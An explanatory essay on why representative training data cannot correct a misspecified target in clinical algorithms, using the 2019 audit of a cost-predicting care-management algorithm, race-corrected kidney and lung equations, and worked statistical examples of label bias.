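# Why representative data cannot fix a misspecified target: the evidence from clinical algorithms

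## Targets, labels and samples in clinical prediction

Health systems in the United States use prediction algorithms to find patients with complex illnesses and offer them extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that one widely used algorithm, trained to predict medical bills, gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients.

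A common remedy for an unfair algorithm is representative data, meaning records from people whose make-up matches the population the algorithm will serve. It is unclear how this would help an algorithm that uses spending to measure illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the bills in any additional records of Black patients would also understate illness on average. Medicine is a good place to study this problem because medical societies have publicly refitted several of their standard formulas since 2020, and for some of these, laboratory measurements of the true quantity can show which version is more accurate.

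### One patient record

In this invented example, a 58-year-old woman has diabetes and high blood pressure, and her chart lists her race as Black. In the past year she saw her doctor four times and went to an emergency department once. A blood test measured her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, at 1.2 milligrams per decilitre. Her insurer paid $6,000 for her care. Her clinic must decide whether to offer her a place on a programme with a dedicated nurse.

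The target is what the clinic wants to predict, in this case a patient's need for care next year. Charts don't record need directly, so the model's developers must choose a quantity that is recorded and train the model to predict that. This quantity is the label. A label that stands in for a target that isn't recorded directly is a proxy label, as next year's bill is for need. The inputs are the data available to the model beforehand. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the cost algorithm's inputs were a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race.

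Now suppose the woman cannot get time off work, misses two specialist appointments, and has a bill of only $4,000 while her diabetes gets worse. The $4,000 is accurate, but it is a poor measure of how much care she needs. Gaps like this would mostly make the predictions less precise if they occurred at random across patients, but if they affect one group more than another, the result is label bias. Label bias is one form of a misspecified target, in which developers train or judge a system on a quantity that differs systematically from what its users want.

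In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) describe a misspecified target as distinct from other mechanisms of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. One likely reason is that the usual check compares a model's predictions with the labels, so a model that accurately reproduces a bad label scores well. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises this "label-matching" idea of accuracy because labels are, at best, imperfect versions of what decision-makers care about.

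Calibration shows how the check can mislead. A score is calibrated if predicted and actual values agree among people who receive the same score: if the model predicts $5,000 for the woman and for a thousand other patients, their bills should average about $5,000. To test for racial bias, an auditor can ask whether Black and White patients with the same score also have the same average outcome. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, the condition is

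E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

The auditor has to choose the outcome, Y. The cost algorithm roughly passed this test when Y was the next year's health care costs, but failed it when Y was illness.

The sample is the set of records from which the model learns. Sampling bias is a mismatch between that set's make-up and the population the model will serve, and it does real harm. If the clinic's model had learned from the records of a hospital with few Black patients, it might handle the woman's record badly simply because too few of those records resembled hers. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025), a perspective on race in health AI, gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and works less well on Black patients. The perspective attributes this largely to the developers' reliance on data from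 mostly White patients. It mentions cost as a proxy for need separately, as a misuse of available data.

A model can have a label problem without a sampling problem. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) built a small model of diabetes risk from about 18,000 people in a US national health survey. Their label combined a blood test with whether a doctor had ever told the person that they had diabetes. They point out that if they had used only the doctor question, with the same people in the sample, the model would have come closer to predicting diagnosis than disease, and it could have underestimated risk in groups with less access to doctors.

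### Clinical equations and race correction

Much of the evidence concerns clinical equations, which are far simpler than the cost algorithm. A clinical equation is a published formula that a doctor or laboratory uses to calculate an estimate or a risk from a few facts about a patient. Researchers usually derive it by regression, which finds the weights on the inputs that best fit the outcomes in a study sample. It therefore has a target, a label, inputs and a sample, like any other prediction system.

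A race correction, or race term, is a part of such an equation that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek et al., 2025) describes its simplest form as a number by which the equation multiplies the result. The kidney equations worked this way. Doctors estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, from creatinine, age and sex, because measuring it directly is laborious. For the woman in the example, the equation that CKD-EPI, a research collaboration, published in 2009 gives an estimate (eGFR) of about 50 millilitres a minute, for a body of standard size. Because her chart lists her as Black, the equation then multiplies this by 1.159 and returns 58, which indicates healthier kidneys even though her creatinine, age and sex are the same.

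The developers adjusted for race because Black people had higher average creatinine than White people. One proposed explanation was that Black people had more muscle, which releases creatinine, but later analyses cast doubt on this. An older equation, MDRD, had used a larger factor of 1.210. The 2009 study included more Black patients and produced a smaller correction, which is consistent with the view that better samples make better equations. But the correction did not disappear, and including more patients could not by itself explain why their creatinine differed.

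Other race terms added points to a score or shifted a probability, not all in the same direction. The table lists five of them. Their sizes come from the survey *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), and their status in May 2026 comes from *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026).

| Tool | Effect of the race term in 2020 | Position in May 2026 |
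|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (eGFR) | Raised the estimate for Black patients by 16% or 21%, depending on the equation | Societies dropped race |
| Lung function (spirometry) | Lowered the expected value by 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients | Societies dropped race |
| Vaginal birth after caesarean | Lowered the estimated chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | Society dropped race |
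| Heart surgery risk | Raised the risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586% for Black patients | Society kept race |
| Fracture risk (US version) | Multiplied women's risk by 0.43 (Black), 0.50 (Asian) or 0.53 (Hispanic) | Society kept race |

### From the 2020 survey to the revisions

In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Vyas and colleagues published what they called a partial list of clinical algorithms that use race, with thirteen entries across eight specialties. They objected less to any single coefficient than to the reasoning that put race in the formulas. Researchers ran a regression, found that race correlated with the outcome, and added it, often without explaining why it should matter. The surgeons' society acknowledged of its own calculator that "we do not know the underlying mechanism". In the study behind the calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean,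 marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success, but the developers left them out and kept race.

The article recommended that doctors consider whether a race correction rests on robust evidence, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism for the racial difference, and whether using the correction would relieve health inequities or make them worse. These are sensible questions, but the article contained no new patient data, and most of the harms it describes are stated as possibilities. A higher estimate of kidney function may delay referral to a specialist, and a higher estimated surgical risk could steer a patient away from an operation. The strongest evidence against a particular race term concerned a kidney stone score that gave three extra points, out of thirteen, to anyone not identified as Black. When other researchers tested that score on new patients, race did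 not predict stones.

Vyas and colleagues cite the cost algorithm to show that race adjustment can build inequity into care. It is an odd example because that algorithm had no race term to remove. It led to less care for Black patients, the outcome feared from the race-corrected equations, but by a different mechanism.

Medical students led the early campaign to remove race from clinical algorithms, which grew after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. That year the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which in 2021 recommended taking race out of the kidney equation. The US transplant network made the new equation mandatory from July 2022, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) reports that developers had revised at least eight algorithms without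 race by May 2026. Adibi and Sadatsafavi group the societies' revisions into lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk, and vaginal birth after caesarean. The two societies that kept race argued that dropping it would reduce accuracy too much and particularly disadvantage underserved patients. At least 42 clinical calculators still use race or ethnicity.

### Three different faults

"Racial bias in an algorithm" can name at least three faults, and they call for different repairs.

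The label may record something other than the target. The clearest example is using cost as the label when the target is need. Another is the Framingham Risk Score, an early calculator that doctors used when deciding whom to treat with statins, which predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure. Coots and colleagues note that heart failure was more common among Black people, so a Black patient's coronary risk could understate their overall risk of heart disease. Correcting this kind of error requires predicting a different outcome.

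An input may measure a correct target poorly. Doctors who order a kidney test want to know the filtration rate, and the researchers who fitted the equations used measured filtration as their label. The weak input is creatinine, because its level in the blood depends on more than filtration. The remedy is a better input, which researchers can check by comparing the resulting estimates with filtration measured directly in a group of volunteers.

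People may also disagree about the standard used to define a label. A spirometer measures the air a patient can blow out, and clinicians compare that volume with the value a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The conventional lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of the healthy reference group, so the choice of group determines who counts as ill. Black Americans have lower volumes on average than White Americans. If the cause is polluted air, dangerous work or poverty, a separate standard for Black patients would classify damage as normal. If the cause is harmless variation in body build, a common standard would misclassify some healthy people as sick.

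Laboratory measurements can settle a dispute about kidney function, but not this one about lung function. As Adibi and Sadatsafavi put it, reference equations predict a counterfactual, namely the lung function that people with diseased or possibly diseased lungs would have if they were healthy. Nobody can observe this, so these patients have no correct label. Vyas and Levy, who support the new lung equations, concede the contrast with kidney function and say that the lack of a gold standard has slowed the equations' adoption. A good sample doesn't help much either. The first widely used race-specific lung equations based on a representative sample of the US population appeared in 1999. Researchers could use that sample to estimate the average lung volume in each group very well, but not to determine which average doctors should call normal.

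A single revision often changes several of these things at once. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, compares cardiology's move from its 2013 equations to a newer set called PREVENT with the removal of race from the kidney equation. Both changes removed race, but PREVENT also added heart failure to the outcomes it predicts and introduced a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. If the new equations treat Black patients better or worse than the old ones, the missing race term is only one possible reason. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that removing race is not enough, because historically biased data continue to shape the model.

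### The claim under test

A representative sample does not correct a wrong label, and this is close to a matter of logic. If medical bills understate how ill Black patients are across the country, they will also do so in a perfectly representative sample. Logic does not settle whether faults in the label, the instrument or the standard can matter more than faults in the sample. That depends on the size of each fault, and a label can be slightly off while the sample is terrible.

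The claim fails in cases where the label follows the target closely, the inputs measure what they should, nobody seriously disputes the standard, and adding the missing patients to the data removes most of the error. The pulse oximeter may be such a case, although a sensor that reads oxygen through the skin could also count as a poor instrument. A clean comparison would change the label and the patients one at a time and measure both effects against the same target. Few studies do all of this. A before-and-after comparison of two published equations is a weak substitute because the equations usually differ in their patients and inputs as well as in the race term.

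## Statistical theory: what more data can and cannot correct

Developers usually fit a prediction model by minimising squared error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels. Take all the patients whose records look the same to the model. The single number with the smallest squared error for them is their average label. If half of them go on to cost $2,000 and half $10,000, the best prediction is $6,000, although nobody's bill is $6,000. Write X for the inputs, L for the label and T for the target. The ideal prediction for a patient with inputs x is then

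E[L | X = x],

the average label among patients with those inputs. The target does not appear in it.

With enough records, a flexible model gets very close to the average label given the inputs. The classic result is a theorem that the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 about methods that predict a patient's label by averaging the labels of similar past patients. *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance* (2023) explains that such methods can converge on this average whatever the distribution of the data, as long as the label has a finite average. The theorem does not guarantee any particular speed. *Distribution free M-estimation* (2025) notes that convergence guarantees of this sort cannot hold uniformly over all distributions without further assumptions, so no number of records is large enough for every problem.

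### Two parts of the error

Suppose that, after training on n records, the model predicts f(x) for a patient with inputs x. The best possible prediction of the target from the same inputs would be E[T | X = x]. The difference between them has two parts:

f(x) − E[T | X = x] = (f(x) − E[L | X = x]) + (E[L | X = x] − E[T | X = x]).

The first bracket, the sampling part, is the distance between the fitted model and the average label. It shrinks towards zero as n grows if the model is flexible enough. The second bracket, the label gap, is the distance between the average label and the average target, and it does not depend on n.

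Even a perfect estimate of E[T | X] would miss individual patients, because two people with identical records can have different needs. The full squared error against the target is therefore

E[(T − f(X))²] = E[(T − E[T | X])²] + E[(f(X) − E[T | X])²].

Better inputs can reduce the first term, but more records of the same kind cannot. The second term contains the sampling part and the label gap, and it approaches the average squared label gap as the number of records grows.

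The model's error need not fall as records are added. If a model trained on few records errs in the opposite direction from the label gap, the two errors partly cancel, and adding records then removes the error that was offsetting the gap. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) report experiments in which disparities between groups widened as they added records with biased labels.

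### Need and cost in two groups

A hypothetical health system serves two groups of equal size, A and B. Need is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 in each group, so a tenth of each group has a need above 90. In group A, cost equals need. Patients in group B get less care for the same illness, so their cost is 0.8 times their need. The model's inputs describe each patient's illnesses in enough detail to determine need, and they also identify the patient's group. After enough training, the model correctly predicts a cost of t for an A patient with need t and 0.8t for a B patient with the same need.

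The health system admits everyone with a predicted cost above 72 to its care programme. In group A, it admits patients with a need above 72, who make up 28% of the group. In group B, it admits only those with a need above 90 (since 0.8 × 90 = 72), who make up 10%. Overall, the programme takes 19% of patients. If the health system filled the same number of places by need, the cutoff would be 81 and it would admit 19% of each group. With 1,000 patients in each group, 90 B patients with needs between 81 and 90 lose their places to 90 A patients with needs between 72 and 81.

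The label gap is zero in group A and −0.2t in group B, where its root mean square is about 11.5 points.

Now suppose the 10,000 training records include either 500 B patients (5%) or 5,000 (50%). Suppose also that bills vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 50 points, and that the model estimates the ratio of cost to need in group B by least squares. The estimate centres on 0.80 in both cases, with a standard error of about 0.04 for 500 B patients and about 0.01 for 5,000. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not move it towards 1, the ratio a model would have to use to rank patients by need. Apart from sampling error, admissions stay at 28% and 10%.

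The same disparity can arise when the inputs don't include race or anything like it. Suppose the model's only input is last year's cost, and that neither need nor the level of care changes from year to year. An A patient with a need of 72 and a B patient with a need of 90 both cost 72 last year and will cost 72 next year, and the model correctly predicts 72 for each. Admissions are again 28% and 10%. B's share of the training data is irrelevant too, since last year's cost predicts next year's cost equally well in both groups. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost also used detailed past costs, but not race, as inputs.

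There is an exception. If the inputs reveal need and nothing else, the model cannot distinguish an A patient from a B patient with the same need, so it predicts the average of their costs. With a share p of B patients in the training data, that average is

(1 − p) × t + p × 0.8t = (1 − 0.2p) × t.

This rises with need for every value of p, so predicted cost ranks patients correctly. B's share changes only the level.

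| Inputs reveal | B's share of training data | Predicted cost at need t | Admitted if the programme has places for 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need and group | 5% | t in A, 0.8t in B | 28% of A, 10% of B |
| Need and group | 50% | t in A, 0.8t in B | 28% of A, 10% of B |
| Need alone | 5% | 0.99t | 19% of each |
| Need alone | 50% | 0.90t | 19% of each |

The level still matters if the health system uses a fixed cutoff instead of a fixed number of places. With a cutoff of 72 and need as the only input, the programme would admit 27% of each group in the 5% case and 20% in the 50% case.

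Most real inputs fall between these extremes, and there a representative sample can make matters worse. Suppose the inputs reveal a patient's need and whether the patient lives in a certain postcode, home to 80% of B patients and 20% of A patients. When B patients are 5% of the training data, they make up only 17% of the training patients from that postcode, and the model predicts 0.965t for patients who live there and 0.997t for everyone else. When B patients are 50% of the data, they make up 80% of the training patients from that postcode, and the predictions are 0.84t and 0.96t. Adding B patients strengthens the association between the postcode and low bills, so the model ranks people who live there further below equally sick people elsewhere.

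Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove that if the error in the label depends only on group, a model that estimates the label perfectly inherits that error to the extent that its inputs reveal group. Leaving group out of the inputs may not help much. When they removed gender from 1,112 applications to a master's programme, a simple model could still tell a randomly chosen man from a randomly chosen woman 99.6% of the time. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern in seven public datasets. Removing a group's members from the training data usually had little effect on fairness, while biased labels had a much larger effect, especially where the inputs revealed group.

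### Why a check against the label passes

Developers test the model on held-out records with the same kind of label as the training data, so the test measures the distance between f(X) and L. That distance does not include the label gap, and a larger test set only makes the measurement more precise.

In the example with need and group as inputs, patients with a predicted cost of 72 have bills that average 72 in both groups, so the score is perfectly calibrated to cost in each. But need is 72 for the A patients and 90 for the B patients.

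Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show the problem with real data in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, using a diabetes model like that of Coots and colleagues. They trained the model on doctors' diagnoses alone, with age, body mass index and race or ethnicity as inputs, and compared its predictions with a label that also used blood tests. The model underestimated diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They point out that a model can do this even when it is well calibrated to doctors' diagnoses. Including race as an input did not solve the problem because the model was predicting diagnosis rather than diabetes itself.

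The check can also reject a model that ranks patients correctly. The model whose only input is need, trained on equal numbers of A and B patients, predicts a cost of 72 for everyone with a need of 80, but the A patients among them cost 80 on average and the B patients cost 64. An auditor who compared predictions with bills would conclude that the model overstates costs in group B. The standard repair, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also describe, is to add group membership to the inputs. Here that would make the cost predictions more accurate, but it would change admissions from 19% of each group to 28% of group A and 10% of group B. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove more generally, in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that adding inputs can improve the fit to a proxy label and worsen the fit to the target.

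### Three kinds of label bias

Li and colleagues also put the definition of label bias into symbols. The label is biased if

P(L = T | A) ≠ P(L = T | B).

The formula is narrower than the definition in words. Suppose clerks wrongly mark a tenth of A patients as ill and a tenth of B patients as healthy. The probability of a correct label is then 90% in both groups, although the labels favour one of them. But the definition does show that nobody can establish label bias from the training data alone, because the same column of bills is a biased label for a clinic that wants to find the sickest patients and a good one for an insurer that wants to set a budget.

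The paper distinguishes three ways the bias can arise. One is a construct gap, in which the label records a different concept from the one users care about, such as cost instead of need or rearrest instead of reoffending. Construct gaps often arise because developers reuse data collected for another purpose. Insurance claims, for example, are detailed and complete because people get paid based on them.

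In label measurement bias, the concept is right but the instrument makes larger or more frequent errors in one group. Li and colleagues give the pulse oximeter as an example. In one study they cite, the device missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model trained to adjust a ventilator with oximeter readings as its labels would reproduce those errors. Using the readings as inputs causes a different problem, since the label could then be correct.

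Human labelling bias arises when people supply the labels and their judgements systematically disfavour a group. For instance, tweets in African American English are up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". A common remedy for unreliable annotators is to average the answers of several. This reduces random disagreement but not a prejudice the annotators share, so with enough of them the average converges on the biased judgement.

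The three can occur together. For example, a company that uses past promotions as a label for skill has chosen a concept other than skill, and it also relies on the judgement of the managers who decided whom to promote.

### Accurate labels and counterfactual targets

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that the problem often remains even when the label records the right concept without error. Target specification bias is a mismatch between how decision makers define the target and how the labels represent it. Tal argues that in medicine it commonly arises because labels record what happened under the care patients actually received, while doctors want to know what would happen under some other care.

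The leading example dates from 1995, when a team including Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. A neural network performed well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as higher risk about 86% of the time. But a more readable, rule-based model trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors thought this was probably because they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that followed the model would have treated these patients as low-risk and given them lower priority for a bed.

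There was no reason to think the deaths had been miscounted, and death was the outcome the doctors cared about. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die under ordinary care and 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. If the hospital sends every asthmatic patient to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5%, and the model correctly predicts that they die less often than the others. But the doctor deciding on admission needs to know their 20% risk under ordinary care. The records do not contain this figure because no asthmatic patient received ordinary care, and ten more years of admissions under the same policy would not supply it. Tal makes the same point about gathering more data from the same hospital.

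"Died" and "would have died under ordinary care" are different quantities, so in the error formula, the difference between 5% and 20% is a label gap like any other. But Tal has a good practical reason to separate this case from those such as using cost as a label for need. A clinic that has been predicting cost can look for a more direct record of illness, but no hospital has a record of what would have happened to a patient under care that the patient did not receive.

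Researchers can sometimes estimate the counterfactual for groups of patients. If doctors had sent some asthmatic patients to intensive care and others to an ordinary ward for reasons unrelated to their risk, researchers could compare the two groups. A randomised trial would arrange this deliberately, but here it would mean withholding intensive care from people who probably needed it. Otherwise researchers must rely on assumptions about how doctors chose the treatment. Tal compares this with how physicists evaluate atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce, so physicists estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal and include the uncertainty in its stated accuracy.

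### When a proxy is harmless

A proxy label does no harm if its error is random. Suppose L = T + S, where the error S is independent of the inputs. Then

E[L | X] = E[T | X] + E[S],

and the model's predictions are off by the same constant for everyone. If the errors average zero, they are not off at all. Random error makes the labels noisier, so the model needs more records to reach a given precision, and in this situation more data really is the remedy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that in this case the usual advice to include every available input also holds.

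Some systematic errors are harmless too, if the users only need a ranking. Suppose the label is a diagnosis in the patient's chart, and that charts miss 30% of people who have the disease and wrongly list 5% of those who don't. If a patient's true risk is r, the average label is

0.70 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r) = 0.05 + 0.65r.

Label errors can turn a true risk of 20% into 18%, and 50% into 37.5%, without changing the order of the risks. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) explains that errors depending only on the true class leave the best ranking intact and change only the threshold for classifying someone as ill. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extend the result to error rates that vary from case to case. Roughly, the ranking is preserved if errors are most common in the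 hardest cases to classify and become rarer as the true class becomes clearer.

Ranking patients by predicted risk becomes unreliable when chart errors differ by group and the model's inputs reveal group. Suppose charts miss 30% of cases in group A and 50% in group B, and in both groups wrongly record the condition in 5% of patients who don't have it. A group B patient with a true risk of 50% then gets a prediction of 27.5%, while a group A patient with a true risk of 35% gets 27.75%. Doctors working down the list would see the lower-risk patient first.

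These results all concern a model that ranks people without changing the data, and they may not hold once a system acts to raise its own score on the proxy.

### When the sample is the real fault

If the label gap is small, sampling can account for most of the error. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers, probably because the training data contained too little Black speech. A correct transcript is a good label for any speaker, so the remedy is more recordings of Black speakers. Even with a bad label, a tiny sample may be the more urgent problem. In the need-and-cost example, with only about 19 B patients in the training data, the standard error of the cost ratio would be 0.2, as large as the label's error.

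The make-up of the sample can also matter however large the sample is. Suppose the label records need correctly and the only input is a blood marker, which equals need in group A but runs 10 points higher than need in group B. Because group is not an input, the model predicts the average need of all training patients with a given marker value. Away from the ends of the scale, training data with 5% B patients produce predictions that overstate need by 9.5 points in group B and understate it by 0.5 in group A. With 50% B patients, the errors are 5 points each. If half the population belongs to group B, a representative sample therefore nearly halves the error in that group but increases the error in group A. Adding group to the inputs, as a race term does, would remove both errors, as would using a marker that had the same relationship to need in both groups.

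Developers can achieve the same shift without recruiting anyone by reweighting, or counting each B record more heavily during training. If the inputs reveal group and the model is flexible, reweighting doesn't change the best prediction for each kind of patient, because each kind has its own average. Menon and colleagues note that it may change the predictions of a restricted model, such as one that has to fit a single straight line to everybody. It also changes predictions when the inputs don't reveal group, as with the blood marker. The model then estimates the average need at a given marker value in a population with the weighted mix of A and B, and each choice of weights defines a different population. The newer lung equations use weights of this kind, so their "normal" value depends partly on the choice of weights.

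Some reweighting methods also try to correct the target itself. They give more weight to records whose labels are more likely to be right, or adjust the training error for each group's rate of wrong labels. Isley and colleagues caution that these methods depend on strong assumptions about how the bias entered the labels. In the need-and-cost example, a developer could recover need exactly by dividing every B patient's bill by 0.8, but would first have to know that figure, which cannot be worked out from the bills alone.

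## An audit of a hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Researchers who audit a commercial algorithm usually work from its outputs, because the company does not disclose the training data or the objective. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, worked with a large academic hospital and could see the algorithm's inputs and scores, and they knew what its maker had trained it to predict. They also had each patient's later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results.

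The hospital used the scores to select patients for a care management programme, which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are limited because the programme is expensive. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

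The study covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the data include about 100,000 yearly records, 11.9% of them from Black patients. All the patients had insurance, mostly commercial.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers measured health mainly by the number of chronic conditions a patient had in the year the score was predicting. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated from earlier studies that this gap implies a 30% difference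 in mortality.

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm predicted cost, as its maker had trained it to do, about equally well for both groups.

Both results can hold because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

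Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone in the study was insured. The researchers suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that Black patients' relationships with doctors also play a part. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that those who saw a Black doctor took up more preventive care. The audit could not show how much of the $1,801 was due to each cause, but any of them would make patients' costs understate how ill they were.

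The researchers ran a simulation to translate the gap into programme places. They replaced a White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation behind the second figure used the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, so the figure is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation also never brought in a sick White patient from below the threshold. A programme that took the sickest patients would have admitted some, so its Black share would probably have been lower than 46.5%.

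### Why the usual checks would have passed it

The figures from the 2019 audit support Mullainathan and Obermeyer's later point that this kind of bias is hard to detect. An auditor would not have found race among the inputs. Average scores would have looked fine, with Black patients at the 52nd percentile and White patients at the 50th. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those automatically selected, so an auditor checking representation might even have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The algorithm was also well calibrated to cost in both groups.

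None of these checks reveals that the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients. A fair ranking by need would have put many more Black patients near the top. An auditor can see this only by comparing the scores with a measure of health that the algorithm was not predicting.

The manufacturer had the data to make that comparison, but outside researchers found the bias first. When they contacted the company with their results, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

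Part of the explanation may be that researchers often assume a proxy differs from the truth only by random noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that this assumption is why researchers have paid less attention to errors in labels than to errors in inputs. Two years before the audit, Mullainathan and Obermeyer had warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure neither inputs nor outcomes perfectly, and that algorithms could magnify the errors.

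### Changing only the label

An audit of a finished product can show that scores and health diverge, but it leaves some doubt about the cause. The study's most useful evidence on representative data therefore comes from an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's own records. All three used the same patients, inputs (again without race) and training method. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

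The researchers trained each model on a random two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of each outcome and the percentage who were Black.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
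| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers call the models' performance notably similar, which overstates the similarity a little. Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions lowered the top group's share of costs by about a quarter and raised its share of chronic conditions by about two fifths. It also nearly doubled the proportion of the top group who were Black. A developer choosing between the models on accuracy might not have thought the choice mattered much, because every model predicted every outcome reasonably well.

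The make-up of the sample was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain that difference. The experiment changed the label gap in the previous section's error formula and left the sampling part mostly unchanged.

The commercial algorithm learned from a national dataset, whereas the total-cost model learned from a random sample of the patients it would score, which is about as representative as training data can be. But only 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial algorithm. The comparison is loose, since the two models may have differed in other ways and the study did not set out to test this. At the least, training on local patients did not bring the cost model any closer to ranking people by health.

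The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a similar change on the commercial product. They kept its sample, inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The number of excess conditions fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health, which the researchers also used to judge the result. But the trial shows that the manufacturer could remove most of the measured gap without collecting records from new patients.

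### The case for predicting cost

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and patients with the highest future costs might plausibly gain the most from it. Cost was also the industry's standard target. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

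The paper did not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, which hospitals buy from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth responded that the study had found the model highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do." This is true, but the problem is that the model was designed to predict cost.

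Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. The programmes also increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for avoidable costs.

In the audit's experiment, the top group chosen by the model trained on total cost accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs. The model trained directly on avoidable costs reached 21.5%, and a much higher share of the patients it chose were Black. The model trained on chronic conditions rather than any cost reached 18.2%. So total cost had almost no advantage over a measure of health in finding the spending the programme could hope to reduce.

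UnitedHealth also argued that hospitals should not rely on the score alone. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company called the score "just one of many data elements" and said the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, similarly asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it.

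The audit has some evidence on this, because most patients reached the programme by way of a doctor's decision. About 1.3% of the yearly records belonged to enrolled patients, and 19.2% of these were Black. The researchers compared this with simulated programmes that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each level of the score:

- If the hospital had picked patients at random within each level, 18.3% would have been Black. The researchers' test could not distinguish this from the actual figure.
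- If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each level, 26.9% would have been Black.

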